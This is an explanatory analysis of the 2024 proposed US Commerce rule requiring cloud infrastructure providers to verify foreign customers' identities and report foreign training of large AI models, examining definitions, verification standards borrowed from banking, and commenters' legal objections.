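# Who Judges the Customer? Providers and Government in the 2024 Proposed US Cloud Identification Rule

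## What did Commerce propose in January 2024, and why?

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power over the internet to establish who their foreign customers were and keep records of how they had checked. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train certain large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Commerce would have gained a procedure for barring individual foreigners, or customers in a whole foreign country, from American services. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of Commerce that runs export controls, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) and took public comments until 29 April 2024.

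The proposal followed a model from other industries. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that those industries already worked under similar "know your customer" requirements. Banks, for example, must find out who is opening an account before they handle the money. Companies that rent out servers had no such general duty.

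### Rented servers and the people behind them

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic layer of cloud computing. A customer opens an account and receives processing power, storage or a network connection on hardware that someone else owns and maintains. Unlike other online services, IaaS lets customers choose all the software they run, including the operating system. A rented server is therefore closer to an empty computer than to a finished application such as email in a browser. It may be a slice of a physical machine (a "virtual private server") or the whole machine ("bare metal"). A customer can use it to host a shop's website or a program for breaking into other people's networks, and the two accounts may look the same at sign-up.

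The Bureau of Industry and Security said foreign attackers had used servers rented from American companies to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. An attacker can rent a server, carry out the operation, destroy the evidence and move to another server, perhaps with another American company, before investigators can get the records through legal process. Even a prompt demand for records might produce little information. Commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that the industry collected no uniform set of data from new customers, though it normally required an email address and a means of payment.

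Resellers made users harder to trace. A foreign reseller holds an account with an American provider and sells the capacity to its own customers, so the provider knows the reseller but not necessarily the user. Commerce observed that such firms "might not track identity". A demand served on the American provider could then lead to a foreign reseller with no useful records. According to Commerce, the same practices also made it harder for the government to identify victims and help them secure their networks.

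The government had a specific and plausible account of how the abuse worked, but no measure of how common it was. The largest claim came from Robert O'Brien, then National Security Advisor, who wrote in a January 2021 statement that abuse of American IaaS products had played a role "in every cyber incident during the last four years" (O'Brien, 2021). He cited the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds but gave no other cases and no figures, and "every" is hard to credit. Commerce was more careful three years later, conceding that attackers hide their tracks too well for anyone to establish an exact number of attacks.

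### Executive Order 13984

O'Brien was writing about an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), rests mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is also the basis of most American economic sanctions. IEEPA lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate dealings with foreign persons without new legislation. An emergency over malicious cyber activity had been in force since April 2015, so Trump did not need to declare a new one.

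The choice of statute helps explain why the scheme is designed to identify foreigners in particular. It also determined the proposed penalties, because the order itself contained none and Commerce turned to those of IEEPA. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

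Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations on two subjects, identity and exclusion.

On identity, Commerce had to set minimum standards for verifying any foreign person who opened or kept an account. The order listed the records that providers must hold:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone contact;
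- the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account, with the date and time of each access.

Commerce also had to consider the different types of accounts and ways of opening them, and to avoid placing an undue burden on providers. It had to allow for exemptions, which could go to a provider that followed "security best practices to otherwise deter abuse".

The order called for "special measures" that would prohibit accounts or place conditions on them. Commerce could impose these measures on a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining or offering American IaaS products for malicious use, or on customers in a foreign country with "any significant number" of people doing so.

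The order set no standard for how sure a provider had to be that a customer was genuine. It did not define best practices or give a numerical threshold for "significant". It also left open whether every provider would use the same checklist or design its own checks.

### The questions of 2021

The 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposal. In September Commerce published an advance notice, a preliminary step in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. The notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), contains fifteen numbered questions, several of which concern who should decide what.

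Commerce asked whether it should adopt a "blended risk-based approach". Under a risk-based rule, a company fits its precautions to its own assessment of the danger. In Commerce's blended version, the government would set a few minimum requirements and each provider would build the rest of its program around its own operations. Commerce also asked about enforcement. It could act only after someone had traced an attack back to a particular provider, audit providers periodically, or have them report suspicious accounts as they noticed them.

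In a third question, Commerce acknowledged that foreign attackers "often are able to acquire and provide fake names, government documents" and other records. It asked whether continuing checks on existing customers therefore deserved more weight than checks at sign-up.

Commerce received twenty-one comments. According to its later summary, many commenters supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of services, while some thought any such rule would fail because capable attackers would get around identity checks. Most commenters expected substantial costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, singled out the identity requirement as particularly problematic in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021).

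Several asked for risk-based methods so that providers could adjust their checks as new threats appeared. This is reasonable, since a company can change its procedures faster than an agency can amend a regulation. But it would also give providers some of the government's authority, because whoever assesses the risk decides, within limits, how strict the rule is.

Commenters also split over exemptions. Many hoped that Commerce would publish best practices that a provider could follow instead of bearing the costs of the regulation. Others opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the order. By 2023 the Biden administration supported exemptions. In the implementation plan for its National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, it gave Commerce the task of working out "what risk-based prevention approach is sufficient to qualify for an exemption".

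### Executive Order 14110 adds AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose two further duties for IaaS providers (White House, 2023).

Under the first new duty, due within 90 days, a provider would have to report to Commerce whenever a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that might be able to aid cyberattacks. It would also have to bar foreign resellers from selling the service unless the resellers supplied the same reports about their own customers. The second duty, due within 180 days, closed the gap that resellers had left in the 2021 scheme. Providers would have to ensure that foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign person who opened an account with them.

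These reports cover a cloud provider's customers. The same section of the order also required companies developing powerful AI models to report to the government on their own work, but under a different statute, the Defense Production Act. In the letter that transmitted the order to Congress, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based the cloud provisions on IEEPA and the cyber emergency of 2015, the same legal basis as Trump's order.

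Biden left the definition of a reportable model largely to Commerce, which had to determine the "technical conditions" that gave a model dangerous potential and revise them as needed. Until it did, a model counted if its training required more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations and ran on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running continuously at its theoretical limit, would need about twelve days to reach the threshold. The order did not specify how a provider should find out what its customer was training, or how thoroughly it had to check.

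The 90 days ended on Sunday 28 January 2024, and Commerce published the proposal the next day. By then it had missed the deadline in Trump's order by two and a half years, so it seems likely that the AI deadline prompted it to publish the whole package.

### Four instruments and 522 comments

The proposal combined the two orders in a single set of regulations, with four main instruments:

- Customer identification programs (§ 7.302): each provider would maintain written procedures for collecting information on its customers, verifying the foreign ones and keeping the records, and would ensure that its foreign resellers did likewise.
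- The exemption (§ 7.306): a provider could escape the identification duties if the Secretary of Commerce found that it had a sound program for detecting and answering misuse.
- Special measures (§ 7.307): the Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts of particular foreign persons, or of persons in particular foreign countries.
- AI training reports (§ 7.308): a provider would report to Commerce when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a reportable model.

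The proposed rule kept the blended approach of 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that providers could design programs to suit their own services and customers if they met certain minimum requirements. Commerce expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, which was part of the proposal's legal basis, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

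The public response was far larger than in 2021. The law firm Akin Gump counted 522 submissions (*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). Hosting companies commented through the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). Comments also came from software and technology associations such as SIIA (2024) and from civil liberties and consumer groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) and the Consumer Choice Center (2024). Think tanks responded too, including ITIF, which endorsed the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

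### The judgments that someone has to make

Parts of the proposal require no assessment of danger, so two officials applying them to the same facts should reach the same result. A provider would have to keep its records for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it. An individual who owns 25 percent of a customer would count as a beneficial owner, one of the people behind the account whom the provider must also identify.

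Other decisions are risk judgments, which depend on how dangerous a customer, activity or provider seems, or on how much doubt is acceptable. Any scheme for identifying cloud customers has to assign at least six such judgments to somebody.

1. Is the customer foreign? An online application consists mostly of what the applicant has typed. A company with an American address may have owners abroad, and an American may sign up while travelling.
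2. Is the identity credible? A name, a document and a payment card can all agree with one another and still be false. Someone has to decide how much checking is enough before the customer gets a server, and what to do with an applicant whose papers are merely odd.
3. Is the activity malicious? Security researchers and attackers both scan large numbers of machines for weaknesses. The traffic can look much the same, and the difference may lie in permission or intent.
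4. Is a training run dangerous? Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a decision at the start has to rely on proxies, such as the quantity of computation or the customer's own description of the project.
5. Should someone be excluded? Closing one account is a small step compared with barring a person from every American provider, or a country's residents along with that person. The wider the exclusion, the more legitimate users it catches.
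6. Is the provider's program adequate? Precautions that suit a small hosting firm may be hopeless for one of the four companies that dominate the market. A program can also look thorough on paper while staff ignore it.

Neither side is well placed to make all six. A provider can see the account, the payments and at least some of the activity on its machines. The government has intelligence, reports from victims and a view across companies, but it lacks much of what providers know about their own business. Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed, because providers treated that information as a commercial secret. The two sides also have different incentives, since turning away a doubtful customer loses the provider revenue but has no direct effect on the official who orders it.

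The judgments also depend on one another, and nationality comes first. An account that belongs entirely to US persons falls outside the identification rules, so a foreign attacker who passes for an American at sign-up avoids the checks Commerce designed for foreigners.

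## Which services and customers did the rule cover, and who had to work that out?

Before checking a customer's identity, a provider would have had to decide whether its service counted as IaaS and whether the customer was foreign. Commerce defined both terms and left providers to apply the definitions, with IEEPA penalties for mistakes.

### What counted as infrastructure

Commerce copied the definition of an IaaS product in § 7.301 almost word for word from Trump's 2021 order. A product must both provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications.

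The first condition excludes very little. Because it uses the word "or", a service that provides only storage or only a network connection meets it. Free and trial offers count, and it doesn't matter whether the provider helps to run the system or only keeps it available.

Nearly all the limits on which services the rule covers therefore come from the second condition, but Commerce did not define "predefined". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, had described IaaS as letting the customer run "arbitrary software", which suggests a machine that will run anything. "Not predefined" could mean the same, or it could mean whatever the provider has not fixed in advance, even the code of a customer's web page.

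According to another sentence in the definition, the customer "has control over the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". That sentence begins "The consumer typically", so it reads more like a description of the usual product than a requirement. If it is a requirement, the definition covers little beyond rented servers.

The difference matters for "platform as a service", in which the customer brings an application and the provider runs everything beneath it, including the operating system. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, thought the definition already excluded both platforms and finished online applications ("software as a service") because their users work with what the provider supplies. That is right for finished applications but doubtful for platforms. NIST describes platform customers as deploying programs they have created or acquired themselves,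 so the programs are not predefined even though the platform is.

BSA asked Commerce to settle the matter by adding a sentence that would exclude from the definition platform services offered "primarily for the purpose of utilizing the PaaS provider's integrated software tools" and software that users reach over the internet. BSA presented this as a clarification, but for platforms it would probably have been an exemption. BSA's argument that predefined software carries little risk does not apply to code that a customer uploads.

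### The wider version in the preamble

In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a broader account. It wrote that the definition included "all service offerings" in which a customer does not control the underlying hardware but pays a third party for access to it. This drops the software condition altogether and, taken literally, would cover paid webmail. Commerce named three services as examples:

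- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's content on servers near its visitors;
- proxy services, which relay a user's traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else;
- domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into the numerical address of a machine.

Commerce excluded domain name registration, the sale of the names themselves, because the seller provides no processing, storage or network.

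None of the three included services obviously meets the software condition. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* pointed out that customers use proxy and resolution services for predefined tasks, not to run an operating system or other code of their own. The i2Coalition made the same objection in more detail. Customers of a content delivery network choose which content it copies but do not run programs on it. Users of a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that Commerce might class as a proxy, can choose little more than settings such as the server's location. If storing and forwarding a customer's code were enough to meet the condition, email and messaging would be IaaS too.

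The i2Coalition has the better case on the wording, because the definition describes servers. A delivery network that also let customers run their own programs would qualify, but only because of that feature. Commerce's list makes more sense as policy, since a proxy may be as useful to an attacker as a server. Voci (2024), opposing the identity checks for the US Chamber of Commerce, named VPN tunnels among the temporary infrastructure that attackers increasingly use to hide.

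In 2022 the Motion Picture Association argued for including web hosting and domain registration, and according to the i2Coalition, its reading extended even to online advertising and payment processing. The i2Coalition warned that under such a reading, anyone starting a blog would have to go through a customer identification program. The Consumer Choice Center concluded that essentially any cloud service was covered, which overstates the legal text but fairly describes the preamble.

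The i2Coalition proposed two limits. "Software" would mean applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems, and the customer would need "complete control" over the software's contents and capabilities. Choosing from a provider's templates and scripts would not count as complete control. These limits would exclude blogs and proxies, but they might also exclude too much else, since someone who rents a server with a standard operating system does not completely control what that system contains. Restoring NIST's phrase "arbitrary software" would have been a simpler fix.

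Some products were hard to classify. A company that registers a domain name may also resolve it, so a single sale could combine an excluded service (registration) with a covered one (resolution). Voci asked Commerce to confirm that blockchain networks were not IaaS, because a public network has no central operator that could check its users. The proposed definitions offer some support for this view. The identification duties attach to an "account", which means a "formal business relationship" with recorded transactions, and a network that anyone can join without permission seems to involve no such relationship.

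### American companies abroad

The duties fell on any "United States person" that offered IaaS. For companies, this means an entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches, which are legally part of it. A subsidiary is a separate company. Commenters argued in 2021 that the order did not reach foreign subsidiaries. Commerce agreed, and wrote in the preamble that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as a US provider.

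An American group could therefore serve customers through an Irish subsidiary that had no direct duty to identify them. But if the subsidiary held an account with its parent and resold the parent's capacity, it would seem to be a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to ensure that the subsidiary ran an identification program. The definitions do not make clear whether an arrangement within a corporate group is a "formal business relationship" and therefore an account.

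### Who counted as American

The same definition of a US person determined which customers were exempt from the identification rules. It covered citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organised under American law and "any person located in the United States".

Under the last category, a foreign student in Boston is a US person for as long as the student is there. CDT left this category out of its summary of the rule and argued that proving US status would in effect require a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. It reasoned that a driver's licence would not be enough because foreign visitors can obtain one. But those visitors are US persons while they are in the country. A licence does not prove citizenship, though it is some evidence that its holder lives in the United States.

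A customer's location also changes more easily than their citizenship. A foreign student who flies home from the United States becomes a foreign person under the rule, while keeping the same account and password. Location can also mislead, since an American internet address may belong to a proxy used by someone abroad, and an attacker who is in the United States counts as American under the rule.

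Commerce added an ownership test for companies, whose beneficial owners must all be US persons too. Without this test, a foreign attacker could form a company in Delaware and sign up as an American. The beneficial owners include anyone with a stake of at least 25 percent and any individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer.

Trump's order had no such test. Commerce derived the test from the order's definition of a "person", which covers entities as well as individuals. That basis is weak, because a company can count as a person without its owners having obtained the account. The practical reason for identifying the owners of shell companies is much stronger.

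The 25 percent test is simple to apply once a provider has accurate ownership figures. If five foreign partners each owned 20 percent of a customer, all would fall below the threshold. The provider would then have to determine whether any of them had "substantial control". Commerce left that phrase undefined and invited comments on its meaning. It is unclear whether it would cover a chief executive who owns no shares or a lender who can veto major decisions.

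BSA objected that providers would have to search for ownership information on every customer, whatever its size or industry, including public companies. The i2Coalition added that, short of demanding private records, a provider had no standard for knowing when it had found all the owners.

According to the preamble, a provider would also have to verify identities if a foreign beneficial owner joined an American account. Section 7.302(f) therefore calls for procedures requiring customers to report new owners. Yet under § 7.302(d), the whole set of rules stops applying to an account once the provider has determined that the customer and every beneficial owner are American. Read literally, this also removes the duty to report new owners from the accounts where a new foreign owner would matter most.

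### What a provider owed to someone who claimed to be American

Commerce's descriptions of the provider's task varied. The table compares the passages on an applicant who claims to be American. The "fixed list" is the minimum set of data. It matches the records in Trump's order, except that Commerce left out national identification numbers.

| Passage | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| § 7.302(d)(1)(i) | Determine whether the applicant is a US person, using "reasonable due diligence" to establish true identity |
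| § 7.302(d)(1)(ii) | Collect identifying information of a kind that the provider specifies |
| § 7.302(d)(1)(iii) | Nothing, because the fixed list is for a "potential foreign customer" or foreign beneficial owner |
| § 7.302(d)(2)(iv) | Verify, through documents or other methods, that the applicant is a US person |
| Preamble | Collect the fixed list from "all prospective customers", without having to verify the identity of Americans |

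The legal text and the preamble conflict most clearly over who had to supply the information on the fixed list. The i2Coalition took the legal text's phrase "potential foreign customer" to mean anyone who might turn out to be foreign, which is everyone. That reading would reconcile the two texts, but it strains the language, because the neighbouring paragraphs use "potential customer" for any applicant and adding "foreign" ought to narrow the group. Under the legal text, then, Americans would supply whatever the provider chose to ask for, rather than the full list the preamble called for. A cautious provider would probably have collected the full list from everybody.

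The legal text also uses two conflicting verbs, "determine" and "verify", in the condition for releasing an account from the rules. A provider can "determine" that someone is American by weighing the available signs, but "verify" suggests a more formal check.

### Did finding the foreigners mean checking everyone?

The i2Coalition, BSA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all argued that providers could not identify their foreign customers without verifying every customer. Anyone online might be foreign, and a provider can be certain that a customer is American only by checking.

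The argument is sound about asking questions. Providers cannot sort applicants without asking all of them for some information, and § 7.302(d)(1)(ii) explicitly requires them to ask. The argument is less convincing about verification, because Commerce asked for reasonable due diligence and a "reasonable belief" about identity, not certainty. A provider could plausibly accept an applicant whose payment card, telephone number and connection all pointed to the United States, and check more closely when an applicant's details conflicted. But Commerce did not confirm that this would be enough. Given the penalties, the i2Coalition was probably right that providers would verify more people than they had to.

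The argument is weakest on record-keeping. The duty to retain records covers foreign customers and beneficial owners, and Commerce asked whether to require secure deletion of data on accounts that belonged exclusively to Americans. CCIA and CDT expected companies to keep that data anyway, to show auditors that they had done their checks. CDT proposed requiring providers to promptly destroy the documents once they had confirmed someone's US status. That would meet most of the concern if a short note of the check satisfied the auditors.

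The i2Coalition also suggested a safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee compliance. A provider could treat a customer as American, without looking for beneficial owners, if the sign-up came from an American internet address, the billing address was American, or the customer certified US status. Mass-market products for individuals and smaller businesses would be exempt altogether.

This would have ended the legal uncertainty, but it would also have removed most of the rule's value, because an attacker could pass by ticking a box. Stricter checks have limits too. Nothing on the fixed list records citizenship, and Commerce asked whether the list would let providers tell foreign customers from others. Voci noted that attackers who use stolen credentials appear to be US persons. Each provider would have had to decide for itself whether to use a strict check that burdened honest Americans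 or a looser one that stopped only honest foreigners.

Voci proposed limiting the program to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from allied countries and close trading partners. The government would then judge which nationalities were risky. Providers would still have to work out where each customer came from, and attackers would have more exempt nationalities to claim falsely.

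### Did IEEPA give Commerce the power?

The claim that providers must check everyone also supported a legal objection. IEEPA gives power over transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The i2Coalition and CCIA cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, to argue that this power does not cover dealings without foreign property. They argued that if a provider had to collect and keep data on Americans who buy from American companies, Commerce would be regulating purely domestic business.

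The closest thing to a reply to the comments is Trump's 2021 order, which predates them. In it he asserted authority to impose record-keeping duties "with respect to foreign transactions", which leaves open what a provider may have to ask Americans in order to find those transactions. Commerce described the rule's purpose in terms of accounts "in which foreign persons have an interest", which is close to the statute's wording.

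The strength of the objection depends on which version of the provider's duty is correct. If providers ask Americans a few questions and the rules then stop applying to those customers, Commerce can argue that the questions are only a way to find foreign transactions. That argument is harder to defend if providers must collect the full list of information from every American, as the preamble says.

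A second objection relied on an exception in IEEPA that bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the flow of information and informational materials across borders. CCIA quoted a 1994 congressional report to show that Congress meant this exception to apply whatever the format or means of transmission. The i2Coalition argued that identity checks would regulate that flow indirectly by making it more expensive to serve people abroad.

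This argument is considerably weaker for a rented server used for computation than for content delivery, proxies and domain name resolution, which exist to carry information or help it reach its destination. In the preamble, Commerce extended the rule to these latter services, which its own definition barely covered and over which its statutory power was most open to challenge.

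## How were providers to decide whether a customer is who it claims to be?

Once a provider concluded that a customer was foreign, it had to establish who that customer was. Section 7.302 specified the information the provider must collect. The provider was to choose how to check that information, how much doubt to accept and what to do when a check failed, and to write those choices into its customer identification program.

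### The information every foreign customer had to give

Before opening an account, a provider had to obtain the fixed list of information from each foreign customer and each foreign beneficial owner. The list followed Trump's order (name, address, payment, email, telephone and a log of the internet, or IP, addresses used for access), but Commerce made it more specific:

- an individual had to give a full legal name, and an entity every name under which it does or has done business;
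- the address had to come with the locations from which the customer would use the service;
- an entity also had to give the jurisdiction under whose law it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners;
- payment details could include a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet.

A standard list of customer details would help investigators, but it is weak proof of identity because applicants supply nearly all of the details themselves. The list does not include date of birth. The Bureau of Industry and Security also left out national identification numbers after public feedback persuaded it that verifying them would be "unduly burdensome" and was not necessary to establish identity.

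No provider could meet the access log requirement as written, because a new account has no history of access to collect at sign-up. Commerce tied these records to "ongoing verification" of who controls the account, which suggests it wanted providers to add to the log over time. Even then, a beneficial owner who never logs in would leave no IP addresses to record.

BSA asked Commerce to drop the requirement to collect the place of use, because one customer may reach its servers from dozens of locations at once. The objection is strong if "location(s)" means street addresses. But if a list of countries were enough, most businesses could supply it quickly, and investigators could compare it with the IP addresses. Commerce did not specify how precise the answer had to be, and its preamble mentions only an "address".

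### The checks a provider could choose

A provider could verify identity through documents, other methods or both. If it relied on documents, its program had to name those it would accept and explain how it would tell whether they were valid. If it used other methods, it only had to describe them. It might look a company up in a public register or test whether the applicant controls the payment card.

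Commerce gave no such examples in the legal text. It asked commenters whether to require email or payment checks for all prospective customers, and whether to accept digital forms of identification. CDT (2024) argued that Commerce was in effect pushing providers to demand documents, because it left the other methods unspecified, and that it had not explained how to authenticate those documents. BSA expected that providers' staff would have to examine documents in different languages by hand.

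For companies and other entities, the program also had to address when the provider would seek more information about the individuals behind a new account, including those with authority to sign for it. The provider would do this based on its own assessment of the risk, and only if the first checks failed or left it in doubt.

After sign-up, providers would also have needed procedures for "periodic continued verification" of what customers had told them, but Commerce set no interval. One provider might have rechecked every customer each year and another only when a payment card expired. The i2Coalition objected that the duty would extend to everything collected at sign-up, including the addresses of a customer's owners, and thought full compliance "practically impossible". That overstates the burden, because the procedures had to be risk-based. A provider could have argued that low-risk accounts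 needed only an occasional check, though it would have had to guess how often was enough.

### What counted as a reasonable belief?

The provider's procedures had to enable it to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Commerce did not define "reasonable belief". On an ordinary reading, the provider needed grounds that would satisfy a sensible person in its position, but it did not have to be certain or even right. It could therefore have met the standard even if an excellent forgery fooled it, but it would have failed if it accepted a customer without checking anything, even if the customer was honest.

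How much checking was reasonable depended on risk. Commerce defined "risk-based" as based on an "appropriate assessment" of the relevant risks, including those presented by the provider's customers, its services, its ways of opening accounts and the identifying information available to it. Under this definition, a company that gives free trials to anyone with an email address would presumably need stricter checks than one whose sales staff negotiate every contract, but the definition gives no guidance on how much stricter.

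Commerce also did not specify whether it meant the risk that an identity is false or the risk that the customer will do harm. A hobbyist using a pseudonym on a tiny server may be harmless, while a front company for a foreign intelligence service may have flawless papers. The definition of "threat landscape" suggests that Commerce meant harm, since it covers "geopolitical, economic, and technological factors" that providers must evaluate when they design their procedures. Even a small hosting firm would have had to consider geopolitics when deciding which customers to ask for a passport. But the firm had to form a belief only about the customer's identity, and nothing in § 7.302 required it to turn away a customer whose identity was certain but whose purposes looked sinister.

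### A standard adapted from banking

The wording came from the customer identification rule for American banks, 31 CFR 1020.220. The current text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*). The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators issued the rule in 2003 under the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), described the cloud proposal as building on the bank requirements.

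The proposed rule's text closely follows the bank rule's. The "reasonable belief" clause is identical, the factors in the risk assessment are nearly the same, and the paragraphs on documents, other methods, additional checks and failed verification follow in the same order. Commerce even kept a provision letting people without a street address give an Army or Fleet Post Office box, even though those boxes serve the American armed forces and the list in § 7.302 is for foreigners. It left out the bank rule's option of giving the address of a relative or other contact, which would have been more useful.

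The differences affect how much a provider had to do and how much help it had in deciding.

| Subject | Bank rule | Proposed § 7.302 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of verification | "to the extent reasonable and practicable" | Enough to form a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | A reasonable time after the account opens | Before the account opens |
| Date of birth (individuals) and identification number | Required | Not required |
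| Examples of acceptable documents and methods | Yes | No |
| Customers without photo identification | Procedures must cover them | Only the preamble mentions customers without documents |
| Unresolved doubt | Procedures cover when to file a suspicious activity report | Procedures cover redress, with no such report |
| Government lists of terrorists | Bank must check them | No equivalent |
| Retention of identifying data | Five years after the account closes | Two years after closure or last access |

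The phrase "reasonable and practicable" in the bank rule limits the effort a bank must make. A provider could not rely on that phrase, but its program only had to be "appropriate" for the provider's size, products and risks.

A bank that still has doubts about a customer or transaction can file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury. The cloud identification program had no corresponding step, though Commerce asked whether it should require providers to report red flags. Commerce also defined the program to include how a provider would notify customers about the disclosure of their information, but § 7.302 contains no procedure for doing so. The bank rule has a paragraph on notice and provides sample wording.

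Voci (2024) argued that the government should not compare the two industries. International bodies have helped banks develop common standards for checking identity, he wrote, while cloud companies have no such standards and foreign providers generally do not check. This difference matters in practice because the bank rule lets a bank, under certain conditions, rely on another regulated institution's check of the same customer. Section 7.302 of the proposed cloud rule let an American reseller adopt its supplier's written program, but did not provide for relying on another company's finding about a particular person.

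FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* also gives banks official answers to common questions. Banks' experience shows that companies can work under a "reasonable belief" standard when regulators explain it. Commerce borrowed the standard without the explanations, though it asked whether referring to NIST's guidelines on digital identity would help.

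### Could a customer use the account before the checks were finished?

The change of deadline produced a contradiction. Section 7.302(d)(2) calls for verification "prior to opening the Account", but the next paragraph requires a provider to set the terms on which a customer may use an account while the provider is still trying to verify the customer's identity. The two provisions are consistent in the bank rule because a bank may finish its checks after opening the account, but Commerce changed the first provision without changing the second.

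Commerce did not limit the terms for interim use to existing customers, such as those who signed up before the rule took effect or a company that gets a new owner. In the preamble it treated the matter as open, asking whether it "should allow" access before successful verification. It also wanted providers to report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and when each was set up.

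BSA asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts before verification, arguing that customers who had to wait would turn to foreign providers that imposed no delay. One possible compromise is to restrict accounts until the customer is verified, as banks typically do, according to Mayer Brown. This spares the honest majority a wait and limits the damage a malicious customer could do.

Restrictions would matter even more for a rented server, because an attacker needs little time. Voci cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they compromised to others in the victim's network, and that the fastest took two minutes. The figures do not measure how long an attacker needs a rented server, but they suggest that a day of unrestricted access could be enough to do serious harm. BSA's proposal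 would be much safer with tight limits on capacity and outgoing traffic until the checks were complete. Section 7.302 already mentions "restricted permission or enhanced monitoring" as possible terms.

### When verification failed

A provider that could not form a reasonable belief about a customer's identity could refuse to open the account, or allow restricted or closely monitored use while it kept trying to verify the customer. If those attempts failed, it could close the account or impose other measures, and it could offer the customer redress. Its program was supposed to describe when it would use each option.

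The bank rule mentions only closing an account after attempts to verify the customer fail. Commerce added "other measures, such as additional monitoring", so an unidentified customer could apparently keep its server for as long as the provider monitored the customer. But the provider's report to Commerce had to include the date on which it would shut down each account if the customer remained unverified. Monitoring is therefore an alternative to closure under § 7.302 but only a delay before closure in the report, and a provider that chose to monitor an account indefinitely would have had no date to enter.

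In the preamble, Commerce explained that redress was for legitimate customers who failed the checks and for people whose details someone had stolen and used to open an account. The legal text does not require providers to give a rejected customer reasons or to review the decision by a deadline. The i2Coalition warned that people under repressive governments, who rely on services such as VPNs for their privacy, might lose access if a provider could not verify them. They would have a good case for redress, but a provider has little commercial reason to spend staff time on a customer who pays a few dollars a month.

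### An invented applicant

Suppose Norvane, a company registered and based abroad, applies to an American provider for ten servers and offers to pay in cryptocurrency. A foreign citizen who lives abroad owns 30 percent of Norvane and cannot produce any identity documents.

The first steps are clear from the text. Norvane is a foreign customer, and the owner counts as a beneficial owner because 30 percent is above the 25 percent threshold. The provider must collect the fixed list of information from both and try to verify their identities. It may accept the cryptocurrency payment, since Commerce lists wallet addresses among the payment details. The lack of documents does not disqualify the owner, because the provider may use other methods of verification.

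The provider makes most of the remaining decisions. If its program relies on documents alone, the owner fails verification. The preamble would require a plan for customers who cannot produce the requested documents, but § 7.302 contains no such requirement. Another provider might find the owner in a public company register, hold a video call and ask Norvane's bank for a reference. A payment card could have provided one more clue, but a wallet address carries no name. That provider would then have to decide whether the evidence was enough for a reasonable belief, whether the form of payment made Norvane a greater risk, and whether to ask about the people who would sign for the company.

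If the first provider refused Norvane and the second accepted it, both might have complied with the rule. Norvane could apply to the second provider on the same day the first refused it. Section 7.302 allows but does not require providers to share threat information with one another, and a missing passport probably does not count as a threat.

The first provider would also have to decide what to do with the data it had collected on Norvane. The retention period depends on the life of an account, and Norvane never had an account with this provider, so the proposed rule gives no date for deleting the data.

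### Two years of records or 90 days?

For each customer it accepted, the provider had to keep all the identifying information and a copy or description of any document it had relied on. It also had to record how it had checked the customer, the result, and how it had resolved any substantive discrepancy. Commerce chose a two-year retention period so that law enforcement could obtain the records if it later suspected an account of hosting malicious activity.

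The two starting dates, closure and last access, can conflict. If a customer abandons an account without closing it, the provider could perhaps delete the records after two years while the account is still open. Commerce asked whether a foreign person who returned after such a gap should have to supply the information again.

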